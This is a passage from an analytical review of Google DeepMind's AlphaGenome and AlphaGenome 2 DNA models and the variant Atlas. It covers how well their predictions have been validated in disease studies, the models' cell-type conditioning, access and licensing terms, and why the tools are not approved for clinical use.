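Avsec and colleagues reasonably conclude that the methods complement each other, but the small overlap leaves few groups where one method can be used to check the other. The 80% accuracy used to set AlphaGenome's cut-off was measured on eQTLs that GTEx could detect, so it may not apply to the rarer variants where COLOC finds nothing. A predicted direction also doesn't show which gene is responsible for the disease, because one variant can change the activity of several nearby genes.

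### Two disease studies

Outside groups mostly use AlphaGenome after they have run an association study and narrowed the results with statistics. They then use the model to predict how a few of the remaining variants might work. Only some groups test these predictions, and an abstract that mentions both AlphaGenome and laboratory work can easily give the false impression that the laboratory work tested them.

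*Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* combined data from 7,551 patients and about 1.26 million other people. Of the five variants the researchers gave AlphaGenome, one near the gene *ACTB* stood out, with scores in the top 1% in six categories covering DNA accessibility, a histone mark and gene expression. Several of these categories measure related things, so they are fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

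There are also statistical reasons for some caution about the choice of variants. Two of the four fine-mapping methods selected exactly the same high-probability variants, so agreement among three of the four is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimated effects of 48 of the 64 variants that the methods agreed on also differed considerably between the three cohorts.

The researchers then silenced three genes, *TBKBP1*, *XCL1* and *TIMD4*, in a line of T cells, a type of white blood cell. They had chosen these genes using other methods. Silencing the first two changed the activity of several immune genes, but this result provides no evidence about the variant near *ACTB*. AlphaGenome's prediction was additional supporting evidence in this study, and the researchers call it a reason for further work, not proof.

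The colorectal cancer study by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, came closer to a test. The researchers used data from 73,149 patients and 112,467 controls to select four genes, and ran AlphaGenome on one variant for each. In the laboratory, they used reporter assays to compare the two alleles of a variant near each gene. They also measured allele-specific expression, which is how much RNA each allele produces in a cell that has both. Allele-specific expression is the better check because the variant stays in its natural place and both alleles share the same cell.

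Laboratory tests showed clear differences between alleles for *SMAD9* and *FADS1*. At *SMAD9*, the alternative allele lowered reporter activity by 32% in one cancer cell line and 28% in another, and it produced 40% to 44% of the RNA. But for both genes, the variant tested was not the one AlphaGenome had scored. The results support the idea that variants in the two regions affect gene activity, but they do not test AlphaGenome's predictions.

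For *MAP3K2*, the researchers did test the variant that AlphaGenome had scored. The model had predicted changes in expression, but the experiments found none. The two alleles had similar reporter activity in all three cell lines and produced nearly equal amounts of RNA. The result for *ACTR1B* was also negative, and the variant tested was apparently the one AlphaGenome had scored.

The predictions were weak to begin with, so this is less of a failure than it looks. Hu and colleagues counted a track as affected if its quantile score was above 0.90 or below −0.90. A typical common variant would pass that cut-off on about 10% of tracks. The *ACTR1B* variant passed on 7.0% of the RNA tracks and less than 4% of the others, which is below average. The *MAP3K2* variant passed on 12.8% of the RNA tracks and 18.9% of the CAGE tracks, but its largest accessibility score was 0.123, a change of about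 9% if the score uses the usual base-2 logarithm. An assay with three repeats per cell line could easily miss an effect that small.

*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* used a stricter cut-off of 0.99, which seems much better for choosing what to test in the laboratory. The table compares these studies with the blood-group study by Liu and colleagues.

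| Study | What the laboratory did | Did it test variants that AlphaGenome scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Rh blood group | Edited two variants in cells | Yes, and expression fell |
| Severe COVID-19 | Measured both alleles in a reporter assay | Yes |
| Colorectal cancer, *MAP3K2* | Compared both alleles in two ways | Yes, with no effect |
| Colorectal cancer, *SMAD9* and *FADS1* | Compared both alleles in two ways | No, it used other variants |
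| Ankylosing spondylitis | Silenced three other genes | No |

### Predicting differences between individual people

Hawkes's analyses used the Atlas only to help choose which variants to count. They estimated the size of the variants' effects from participants' measured protein levels or BMI, and errors about single variants could partly average out over a whole group. Predicting one person's gene activity from the genome alone is much harder because the model has to predict the direction and size of every variant's effect.

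For some genes, one common variant accounts for most of the difference in activity between people. If the model gets the direction of that variant's effect wrong, it ranks almost everyone in the wrong order, and the correlation between predicted and measured activity becomes strongly negative. This may be why Enformer did so badly on *CUTALP* in Shen's test.

With many variants, the errors weaken the prediction instead. If a gene has many independent variants with equally large effects, and a model gets the sizes right but only 80% of the directions, the correlation between predicted and actual values across people would be about 0.6, because the 20% that are wrong cancel out another 20% that are right. AlphaGenome is weaker at predicting sizes than directions, and errors in the sizes lower the correlation further.

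Good accuracy across genes doesn't help much in predicting how a gene's activity differs between people. Two people's copies of the same gene differ at only a few places, and the resulting difference in activity is usually small.

Even a perfect model that reads only the million letters of DNA around a gene also could not explain all the differences in gene activity between people. A variant on another chromosome can change the amount of a transcription factor, which then changes the activity of many genes elsewhere. Kahn reports that the Atlas preprint lists these indirect effects among its limitations. Diet, age, illness and medicines also affect gene activity.

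The evidence so far shows progress from a low starting point. AlphaGenome did clearly better than Enformer in Shen's test, and the ankylosing spondylitis researchers cite evaluations in which earlier models only partly explained differences in gene activity between people.

Avsec and colleagues had not yet tested AlphaGenome on this task when the *Nature* paper came out. They suggest collecting new training data by measuring more species or by altering regulatory DNA in many experiments. Altering the DNA seems especially relevant to this problem, because a model could learn from two versions of the same human sequence with different measured results. AlphaGenome's original training data did not include such pairs.

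## Predicting effects in particular cell types with AlphaGenome 2

A variant may change a gene's activity in one kind of immune cell and nowhere else, and researchers trying to explain a disease often need to know which kind. AlphaGenome is poor at distinguishing closely related cell types. Google DeepMind built AlphaGenome 2 mainly to do this better.

AlphaGenome learned mostly from bulk measurements, in which a laboratory breaks open all the cells in a sample and measures their contents together. This can hide effects that occur in only one cell type. Suppose one type of immune cell makes 5% of a gene's RNA in a blood sample, and a variant halves the gene's activity in that type only. The sample's total RNA from that gene falls by 2.5%, so even a perfect prediction for the whole blood sample would show hardly any effect.

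AlphaGenome's design makes this worse. The model predicts all its tracks in one run from the same internal numbers, and for most tracks only the last layer distinguishes cell types. Gayoso and colleagues say this is efficient but spreads the model's capacity thinly, which makes subtle differences between cell types hard to capture.

*BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models, includes a test based on 128 regulatory elements in which researchers had measured the effects of mutations in both HepG2, a liver cancer cell line, and K562, a leukaemia cell line. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.532 with a mutation's average effect in the two lines, but only 0.398 with the difference between its effects in each.

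Measurement error may explain part of that drop. If two measurements have independent errors of the same size, their difference has twice the error of their average, so even a perfect model could score lower on the difference. On the other hand, liver and blood cells are easy to tell apart, and two kinds of T cell would probably be much harder.

AlphaGenome is better at telling whole tissues apart. *BEND 2.0* also tested whether one tissue out of 51 could be identified from its predicted gene expression. AlphaGenome's predictions matched the right tissue 68.6% of the time, compared with 45.1% for a competing model, NTv3, and about 2% for guessing.

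Single-cell methods measure RNA or accessibility in individual cells, and large atlases now hold such data for cells from all over the body. These atlases show which genes each cell type uses, but they usually cover too few donors to show how variants affect those genes. Single-cell eQTL studies recruit more donors and look for eQTLs separately in each cell type, but they are mostly limited to tissues that are easy to sample. They also have the same trouble with rare variants and linkage disequilibrium as ordinary eQTL studies.

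AlphaGenome 2 is trained on single-cell data and takes the cell type as an input. Other groups had already tried these steps with sequence models, but according to Gayoso and colleagues, nobody had shown that either step alone substantially improved on general models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome.

### The cell type as an input

AlphaGenome 2 takes as input a million letters of DNA, the species and a condition, which can be a tissue, a cell line, a cell type or a cell state, such as a T cell responding to an infection. The model makes predictions for one condition per run, so comparing a variant's effect in 28 cell types takes 56 runs, one for each allele in each cell type. AlphaGenome needs only two runs for all its tracks.

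The network has the same basic structure as the first model, with an encoder, transformer blocks and a decoder. It receives the condition as a list of 256 numbers. For standard tissues and cell types, it looks up this list in a table learned during training.

The 256 numbers adjust the calculations throughout the network by a technique called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). At each position in the DNA, a layer produces many values, one for each of its channels. FiLM replaces each value x with

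s × x + t

The scale s and the offset t depend on the condition and the channel, but not on the position in the DNA. The scale lies between −1 and 1, so it can shrink a channel's value almost to zero or reverse its sign.

Suppose one channel responds to the motif of a transcription factor that T cells contain and liver cells lack, and its value at some enhancer is 2. If the condition is a T cell, a scale of 0.9 would reduce the value to 1.8. If the condition is a liver cell, a scale of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.1, and the later layers would produce almost the same result as if the motif were missing. At the start of training, every scale is about 0.76 and every offset is 0 for all conditions, so the model treats all cell types alike and has to learn the differences from the data.

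The developers put FiLM layers in every convolutional block and every transformer block. Gayoso and colleagues also trained versions that received the condition only in the decoder or the output layers, and these were hardly better than a model with no condition. Most of the improvement came from using the condition in the encoder and the transformer.

A likely reason is that the transformer combines information from distant stretches of DNA. If the network receives the condition only after this step, it has already mixed information from the enhancers a T cell uses with information from those it doesn't, and the later layers may be unable to separate them.

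### Deriving the condition from gene activity

A table of standard cell types is of limited use to someone studying, say, T cells from patients with a rare immune disease. For such cells, a second network, the cell encoder, computes the condition from the cells' RNA.

The cell encoder is part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a short list of numbers and rebuild the data from it. The autoencoder can rebuild the activity of thousands of genes only if the list captures the main ways cells differ. A small adapter network then converts the cell encoder's list into the 256 numbers that AlphaGenome 2 uses. A researcher can submit up to 256 cells at a time without retraining anything.

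Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, describes a test of AlphaGenome 2 on cells that were new to the model, from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine. The model distinguished vaccine-activated T cells from resting ones. It also predicted that a variant associated with severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells.

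Distinguishing the two groups is a weak test, because the model received their gene activity as an input. The prediction about the variant is more interesting because the condition is the same for both alleles, so the predicted effect has to come from the change in the DNA. Confirming the prediction would take an experiment that compares the alleles in activated and resting cells.

The cell encoder uses only RNA, so it can't distinguish cells that make the same RNA but differ in which stretches of their DNA are open. This could matter for cells that are ready to switch on a gene but haven't yet.

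### Filling in measurements that nobody made

AlphaGenome can predict a measurement in a cell type only if its training data included that combination. AlphaGenome 2 has outputs for each type of measurement, and the condition specifies the cell type. Researchers can therefore request predictions for combinations that no laboratory has measured, a form of imputation.

Suppose laboratories have measured both RNA and accessibility in cell type A, but only RNA in cell type B. The model learns a list of 256 numbers for B by training on B's RNA. From A and many other cell types with both measurements, it learns how accessibility depends on the DNA and the condition. It can then combine B's list with what it learned from the other cell types to predict accessibility in B.

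Imputation is especially useful for DNA methylation, which the first model didn't predict. Methylation is a chemical tag, usually on a C followed by a G, and it often accompanies silenced genes. The training data include it for 185 human conditions, and AlphaGenome 2 can also estimate it for other cell types.

Google DeepMind suggests that such estimates can help scientists decide which experiments to do next, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026). That seems the right use for them, because if cell type B has an unusual pattern of open DNA that its RNA doesn't reveal, the model will probably predict a more typical one.

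### Training in four stages

The developers trained AlphaGenome 2 on bulk data like those used for the first model, plus 3,977 single-cell tracks from 36 human and mouse studies. A single cell yields too little material for a usable track, so each of these tracks is a "pseudobulk" that combines data from cells of one type, keeping different types separate.

| Stage | What the developers trained | What it learned from |
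|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Eight separate models | Bulk and pseudobulk tracks |
| Condition refinement | Only the lists for the conditions and the layers that apply them | The same tracks |
| Distillation | One student model | The eight models' average predictions for randomly mutated DNA |
| Post-training | The link between the cell encoder and the student | Single cells drawn from 107 million human RNA profiles |

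The third stage resembles the first model's distillation, but with eight teachers instead of 64. In the last stage, the developers froze the student's weights, which preserves what it has already learned about DNA. The data from individual cells in this stage therefore add nothing to what the student has learned about DNA sequence and only help to match new cells with suitable conditions.

Like the first model, AlphaGenome 2 trained only on measurements for the reference genomes, so it still has to infer the effects of variants indirectly. The figure of 107 million profiles may therefore exaggerate how much more it could learn about variants.

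Newzroom dot Africa points out that Google DeepMind doesn't say how many of the profiles come from people of African ancestry. This is probably less of a problem for training than in an association study, because the model doesn't learn by relating a donor's variants to that donor's RNA. It could be a bigger problem for the tests, because an eQTL study with few African donors will miss many variants that are common only in African populations, so it can't show how well the model predicts their effects.

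### Finding causal variants in immune cells

The main test used TenK10K, a single-cell eQTL study covering 28 types of immune cell. At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for AlphaGenome. The developers had fine-tuned AlphaGenome on single-cell data for this comparison, an advantage the released version lacks. AlphaGenome 2 also outperformed other researchers' specialised single-cell models.

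In a set containing 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would flag about 333 variants, 300 of them causal. AlphaGenome would flag about 178, 160 of them causal. AlphaGenome 2 would therefore find nearly twice as many causal variants with the same share of false positives, about 10%.

The other 70% of causal variants, 700 in this example, scored below the cut-off. The model probably still predicted some effect for many of them, but gave them moderate scores that many harmless variants also reach. Lowering the cut-off would recover some of these causal variants but would also include more harmless ones. A few of the 700 may not be causal at all, since fine-mapping sometimes picks the wrong variant, and a low score for those would be correct.

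A low score is therefore weak evidence that a variant does nothing. If the test included nine harmless controls for each causal variant, the 33 false leads came from 9,000 controls. In that case, a variant that a researcher initially gives a 50% chance of being causal would have about a 99% chance if it passes the cut-off and about a 41% chance if it fails.

As in the ClinVar tests, precision depends on what share of the listed variants are causal. In a list of 10,000 variants, ten of them causal, the same cut-off would flag about three causal variants and 37 others, so it makes sense to narrow the list first with fine-mapping or other evidence.

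AlphaGenome 2 also predicted the direction of effects better, scoring 43% compared with 23% for the fine-tuned AlphaGenome. AlphaGenome had scored 41% in the earlier test on GTEx tissues, which used a cut-off at which 90% of the predicted directions were right. If the TenK10K figures use the same cut-off, AlphaGenome 2 does about as well in single cell types as AlphaGenome did in whole tissues. The comparison is rough because the two studies contain different variants.

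The result is a clear improvement, but it comes from the developers' own test, which covered only immune cells. These are easy to collect from blood, so there is probably more training data for them than for, say, rare cells in the developing brain. Predictions for such rare cells could be less accurate, and they are harder to check because few single-cell eQTL studies can sample those cells.

### Linking enhancers to genes

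An enhancer does not always act on the nearest gene, and it may act on a gene in one cell type but not in another. Researchers who find a disease variant in an enhancer still have to work out which gene to study and in which cells.

A sequence model can predict which genes' activity would change if an enhancer's DNA changed. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 links distant enhancers to genes better than the fine-tuned AlphaGenome and specialised single-cell models. They used it to predict these links across the genome for different families of cells.

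A model can do well on this task without correctly predicting the size of an enhancer's effect. Suppose disabling an enhancer lowers one gene's expression by 40% and leaves three others unchanged. A model that predicts a fall of 2% for the first gene and 0.5% for the others would still pick the right gene. AlphaGenome was good at identifying which genes enhancers control, but it underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers. AlphaGenome 2 may also underestimate them.

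The developers also tested AlphaGenome 2 on a variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease. Laboratory researchers had recently found that this variant, in a distant control region, makes the gene *ETS2* too active in macrophages, a type of immune cell, in the gut. AlphaGenome 2 correctly predicted both the increase in *ETS2* activity and the cell type. As with the *TAL1* mutations, the developers knew the answer when they chose the example. It is still a more relevant check of this model than *TAL1*, because the known effect was in a particular cell type.

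### Scores for 7 million variants

Google DeepMind used AlphaGenome 2 to score nearly 7 million variants across hundreds of human cell types. Each variant is common or has been linked to a trait in association studies. The scores are meant to help researchers find the likely causal variant, the gene it affects, the direction of the effect and the cells in which it acts.

This should be useful for studying common diseases, where association studies often identify a group of candidate variants without making clear which cell type they affect. It will help less with rare inherited diseases, because the 7 million variants are fewer than one in a thousand of all possible SNVs, and a variant that causes a severe childhood disease is usually too rare to be among them.

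Searching so many scores for the highest ones can produce many false leads. With 300 cell types, for example, 7 million variants make 2.1 billion combinations, before counting the genes near each variant. If one combination in a million had a misleadingly high score, there would be 2,100 false leads. A researcher will probably get more reliable results by choosing a disease region and a few plausible cell types before looking at the scores.

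### Outside tests and the Atlas

There seems to be no independent test yet of AlphaGenome 2, which came out only on 11 November 2026, and outside users have published little about their experience with it. *BEND 2.0* appeared in the same month but tested the first model. Running its comparison of HepG2 and K562 on AlphaGenome 2 would be a good early check of whether the new model improves on AlphaGenome's score of 0.398.

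Outside researchers can run such a check through the online service. They can't yet repeat the experiments on where the condition enters the network, because those require training new versions of the model. Gayoso and colleagues plan to release the code and weights after a journal publishes the paper.

The Atlas still contains the first AlphaGenome model's predictions. Google DeepMind released the Atlas two months before AlphaGenome 2 and has not announced a recomputed version. The company says the Atlas covers hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues, but these are the conditions in AlphaGenome's fixed set of tracks, and users can't add new cell states.

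Recomputing the whole Atlas would take far more computation than the original, because AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate run for each condition. If each run took one second, as it does with AlphaGenome, 10,000 processors would need more than eight years to score all 8.8 billion SNVs in 300 conditions. They could score 7 million variants in less than three days, which may be why the developers chose a much smaller set.

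Better predictions for particular cell types also would not necessarily improve the AVI score, because its ten AlphaGenome inputs combine predictions for all tissues.

For now, a researcher can use the Atlas to shorten a long list of variants, then run AlphaGenome 2 on those that remain in the relevant cell types. The two models will sometimes disagree. If AlphaGenome 2 predicts a strong effect in one type of T cell and the Atlas shows none, the effect may be specific to that cell type, or one of the models may be wrong. Running AlphaGenome 2 on several related cell types would help distinguish these possibilities, because an effect limited to one cell type should be weak or absent in the others.

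## Who may use the tools, and for what

A university geneticist can use AlphaGenome, AlphaGenome 2 and the Atlas for free, but a drug company has to buy a licence. Google forbids anyone to use the predictions to diagnose or treat patients.

### How to get access

| Route | What it provides | Who may use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas website | Variant look-up without coding | Non-commercial users | Free |
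| Atlas downloads | AVI scores, splicing scores and the contributions behind each AVI score | Non-commercial users | Free |
| Online service (API) | Model predictions and Atlas data, through code | Individuals, non-commercial organisations, journalists | Free |
| AlphaGenome weights | A copy of the first model to run on one's own hardware | Individuals, non-commercial organisations, journalists | Free |
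| Skill in Google Antigravity | Atlas look-ups by an AI agent | Non-commercial users | Free |
| AlphaGenome on Google Cloud | The first model, for commercial research | Companies | Licence fee on request, plus computing costs |
| Atlas on Google Cloud | Promised "soon" in September 2026 | Companies | None published at launch |
| AlphaGenome 2 preview | The successor model, for commercial research | A limited group of companies | Not public |

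Antigravity is Google's platform for AI agents, and a skill is an add-on for a particular task. The Atlas skill lets an agent query the Atlas during a longer analysis. Companies that want the first model must ask Google Cloud's sales staff what the licence costs, according to Google Cloud's documentation. They also pay for the computers, which need a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

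AlphaGenome's code has an open-source licence, but Google DeepMind restricts the model's weights to non-commercial use. SiliconANGLE's January 2026 report that Google DeepMind had "open-sourced" AlphaGenome is therefore only partly true.

AlphaGenome 2 is even less open, because Gayoso and colleagues have not yet released its weights or source code. Only the software library that sends requests to Google's computers has an open-source licence, so outsiders can use the model but can't inspect or modify it. 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the commercial version as a small-scale preview.

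### Training other models on the predictions

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service*, dated 25 June 2025, forbid users to train models similar to AlphaGenome on the online service's output. These terms are older than the Atlas and AlphaGenome 2, but in November 2026 Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, listed a ban on training other models on AlphaGenome 2's outputs.

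The ban could affect fairly ordinary research. Avsec and colleagues trained a random forest on AlphaGenome scores to find causal eQTLs. The 2025 terms seem to bar an outside group from doing the same with scores from the online service, because the group would be training a model to predict variant effects.

The rules for the downloaded weights are looser. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows researchers to fine-tune the model or train a new one on its predictions, as long as the result stays under the same non-commercial terms. A university laboratory could fine-tune AlphaGenome on its own measurements and share the new model with another university, but not with a company.

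Companies that pay for AlphaGenome on Google Cloud can't fine-tune it. This is a disadvantage because retraining can help a great deal, as it did in the reporter assay in neurons.

Google DeepMind can start charging for the online service with a month's notice, and it reserves the right to stop offering the weights. If it ends a user's access for breaking the terms, the user must also delete the predictions.

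### Charging drug companies

Drugmakers will have to license the Atlas, whereas the AlphaFold Database was free to use, according to Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*. Google DeepMind expanded the AlphaFold Database to more than 200 million predicted protein structures in 2022.

A large drug company can probably afford a licence fee. A start-up may instead accept the weaker predictions of an older model such as Enformer, which Toolome lists as free for commercial use. Google had published no price when the Atlas came out, according to The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026), so it is hard to say how many companies the fee will put off.

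Joint projects between universities and companies may be a bigger problem. Under the 2025 API terms, a university may not do research on behalf of a company or pass predictions to one directly, although companies may read them in a scientific publication. For example, a university group that finds a promising gene on its own can publish it, and any company can then follow it up, but the group could not use the free service if a company had commissioned the search.

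Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science programme, told Kahn and other reporters that Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, will also need a commercial licence for the Atlas. He did not specify the terms, so it's unclear whether Isomorphic will pay as much as its competitors.

Google DeepMind gave no reason for charging companies when it announced the Atlas. Scientific American mentions reports that the free release of AlphaFold's database led to recent upheaval at DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis's move to Google's parent company, Alphabet. If those reports are right, DeepMind was probably under some commercial pressure, but Google has not confirmed that this is why it charges companies.

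The split between free and paid access also has legal implications, according to The Next Web. The European Union's AI Act exempts models that developers build and release solely for scientific research. A January 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* argued that this test is hard to apply because projects often mix academic and commercial work and their goals change. Selling access makes it harder to claim that a model is solely for research, but companies do research too, so having paying customers doesn't by itself rule out the exemption.

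### What a website changes

More than 3,000 scientists had used the online service by January 2026, and about 9,000 by September, according to SiliconANGLE. These counts don't measure how many scientists use the service regularly, and they exclude anyone who only runs the downloaded model.

SiliconANGLE considers 9,000 a low figure and attributes it to the need to write code. To score a variant through the online service, a researcher has to get an access key, install a software package and write a short program. Google says the Atlas website requires "zero coding skills". A doctor researching a family's unexplained disease can use it to look up a few variants without a programmer's help.

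The Atlas should also save time for groups that do have programmers. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "we don't actually have to compute anything". The downloads are more practical than the website for a whole genome. They also let a hospital group score a patient's variants on its own computers, without sending them to an outside company.

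### Why the tools are not approved for clinical use

Google DeepMind says that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical use. To validate it, researchers would have to define a use in advance, such as finding harmful splicing variants in children with epilepsy, and then measure how often the tool is wrong in such patients. Most existing tests use variants that experts had already classified or patients who had already been diagnosed. Even for those patients, AVI usually ranked the causal variant outside the top 50.

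Xianghua Li of King's College London told the Science Media Centre in January that current AI models were not reliable enough for patient care. Li also said some of the best-performing tools often overstate the risks of certain genetic changes. Such an error could lead a healthy person to have unnecessary treatment, or doctors to stop looking for the real cause of an illness.

Research groups at non-profit hospitals can still use the Atlas to find candidate variants, which a clinical laboratory can then investigate with its own evidence. But research and clinical use will be harder to keep separate once AVI scores appear in Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, because clinical laboratories use such annotation tools.

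### From a high score to a diagnosis

Most clinical laboratories classify variants under guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. The guidelines treat a computer prediction as "supporting" evidence, the weakest of four levels. Geneticists later assigned points to the levels: 1 for supporting, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. Evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points. A variant with a total of 6 to 9 is classified as "likely pathogenic", and one with 10 or more as "pathogenic".

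The scale assumes that a variant starts with a 10% probability of being harmful. The odds after adding up the evidence are then

odds = (1/9) × 350^(points/8)

so each point roughly doubles the odds. In a made-up case, a child has epilepsy and a variant that may disrupt splicing.

| Evidence | Points | Total | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High computer prediction | 1 | 1 | 19% |
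| Variant absent from population databases | 1 | 2 | 32% |
| Laboratory test shows faulty splicing | 2 | 4 | 68% |
| Variant is new in the child, and the symptoms fit the gene | 2 | 6 | 90% |

The prediction and the variant's rarity alone leave the case well within the "uncertain" range. Even these 2 points may be too many if the prediction is an AVI score, because the AVI model was trained using variant frequencies. A laboratory should also not give separate points to AVI, AlphaMissense and a conservation score, since AVI already includes the other two kinds of evidence.

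ClinGen, an American project that sets standards for interpreting variants, has allowed scores from some predictors of protein damage to count as more than supporting evidence. It did so after researchers measured how often harmful and harmless variants fall into each range of scores. For example, if 30% of harmful variants and 5% of harmless ones scored between 25 and 30, a score in that range would multiply the odds that a variant is harmful by six, enough for moderate evidence. AVI would need to be calibrated in a similar way, probably separately for splicing, promoter and enhancer variants because its accuracy differs so much between them.

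When Google DeepMind launched the Atlas, it did not recommend an AVI score above which a variant should be considered harmful. This was sensible because the score is a rank. According to Kahn, the Atlas preprint describes the tool as only one part of the evidence for a diagnosis.

The rest of the evidence has to come from the patient, the family and the laboratory. If neither parent has the variant, it arose anew in the child, which is stronger evidence that the variant is the cause when the disease is severe and both parents are healthy. But everyone has dozens of new mutations, and most are harmless. In a larger family, geneticists can check whether affected relatives share the variant, though relatives who share it usually share nearby variants too, and one of those could be the cause instead.

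A functional test needs a tissue that uses the affected part of the gene. In the *DNM1* case, RNA from blood was inconclusive because blood cells barely use that part. When this happens, the laboratory may have to edit cultured cells or build a minigene.

Finally, the patient's symptoms have to match what is known about the gene. If the disease requires two faulty copies of the gene, the laboratory must also find a second fault and show that it is on the other copy.

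### What the Atlas leaves out

A patient can have a genetic disease without having any high-scoring variant in the Atlas. The main gaps are:

- **Large changes.** The Atlas has no predictions for deletions, duplications or rearrangements of thousands of letters, or for the long repeats that cause diseases such as Huntington's.
- **Unrecorded insertions and deletions.** It covers only those that researchers had already seen in population data.
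- **Combinations.** It scores each variant alone.
- **DNA outside the reference genome.** Some people carry stretches of DNA that the reference lacks, and the Atlas has no positions for variants there.
- **Remote and indirect effects.** These include control regions outside the million-letter window and effects that pass through other regulatory proteins.

Other methods can fill some of these gaps. For example, a laboratory can look for large rearrangements by sequencing DNA in long pieces.

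### What outside experts expect

Greg Findlay, who leads a research group at the Francis Crick Institute in London, called the Atlas "a great resource" in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*. Live Science reports that Findlay was not involved in the Atlas, though Google DeepMind's announcement thanks him for support and feedback. Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, told Kahn that such tools "reach their full value when they're open". His institute also collaborates with Google DeepMind, but his comment reflects poorly on the Atlas, because companies must pay to use it.

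Martin Kircher cautions that AVI won't replace experiments. The caution applies equally to CADD, which Kircher helped develop, so it is hard to dismiss as rivalry. Avsec likewise told Kahn that researchers shouldn't treat the predictions as "the universal truth".

Julia Zeitlinger, who used the Atlas before its release, said that four decades of laboratory work had confirmed only a tiny share of the motifs that AlphaGenome predicts. The Atlas therefore gives biologists many new ideas to test.

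Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute told the Science Media Centre in January that his institute had tested AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments, and that the model performed "very well" but was "far from perfect". Lehner, who has some research funding from Google DeepMind, thinks the most important problem is producing better training data. Most existing biological datasets are too small and poorly standardised, and he wants the new data and the models trained on them to be available to everyone.
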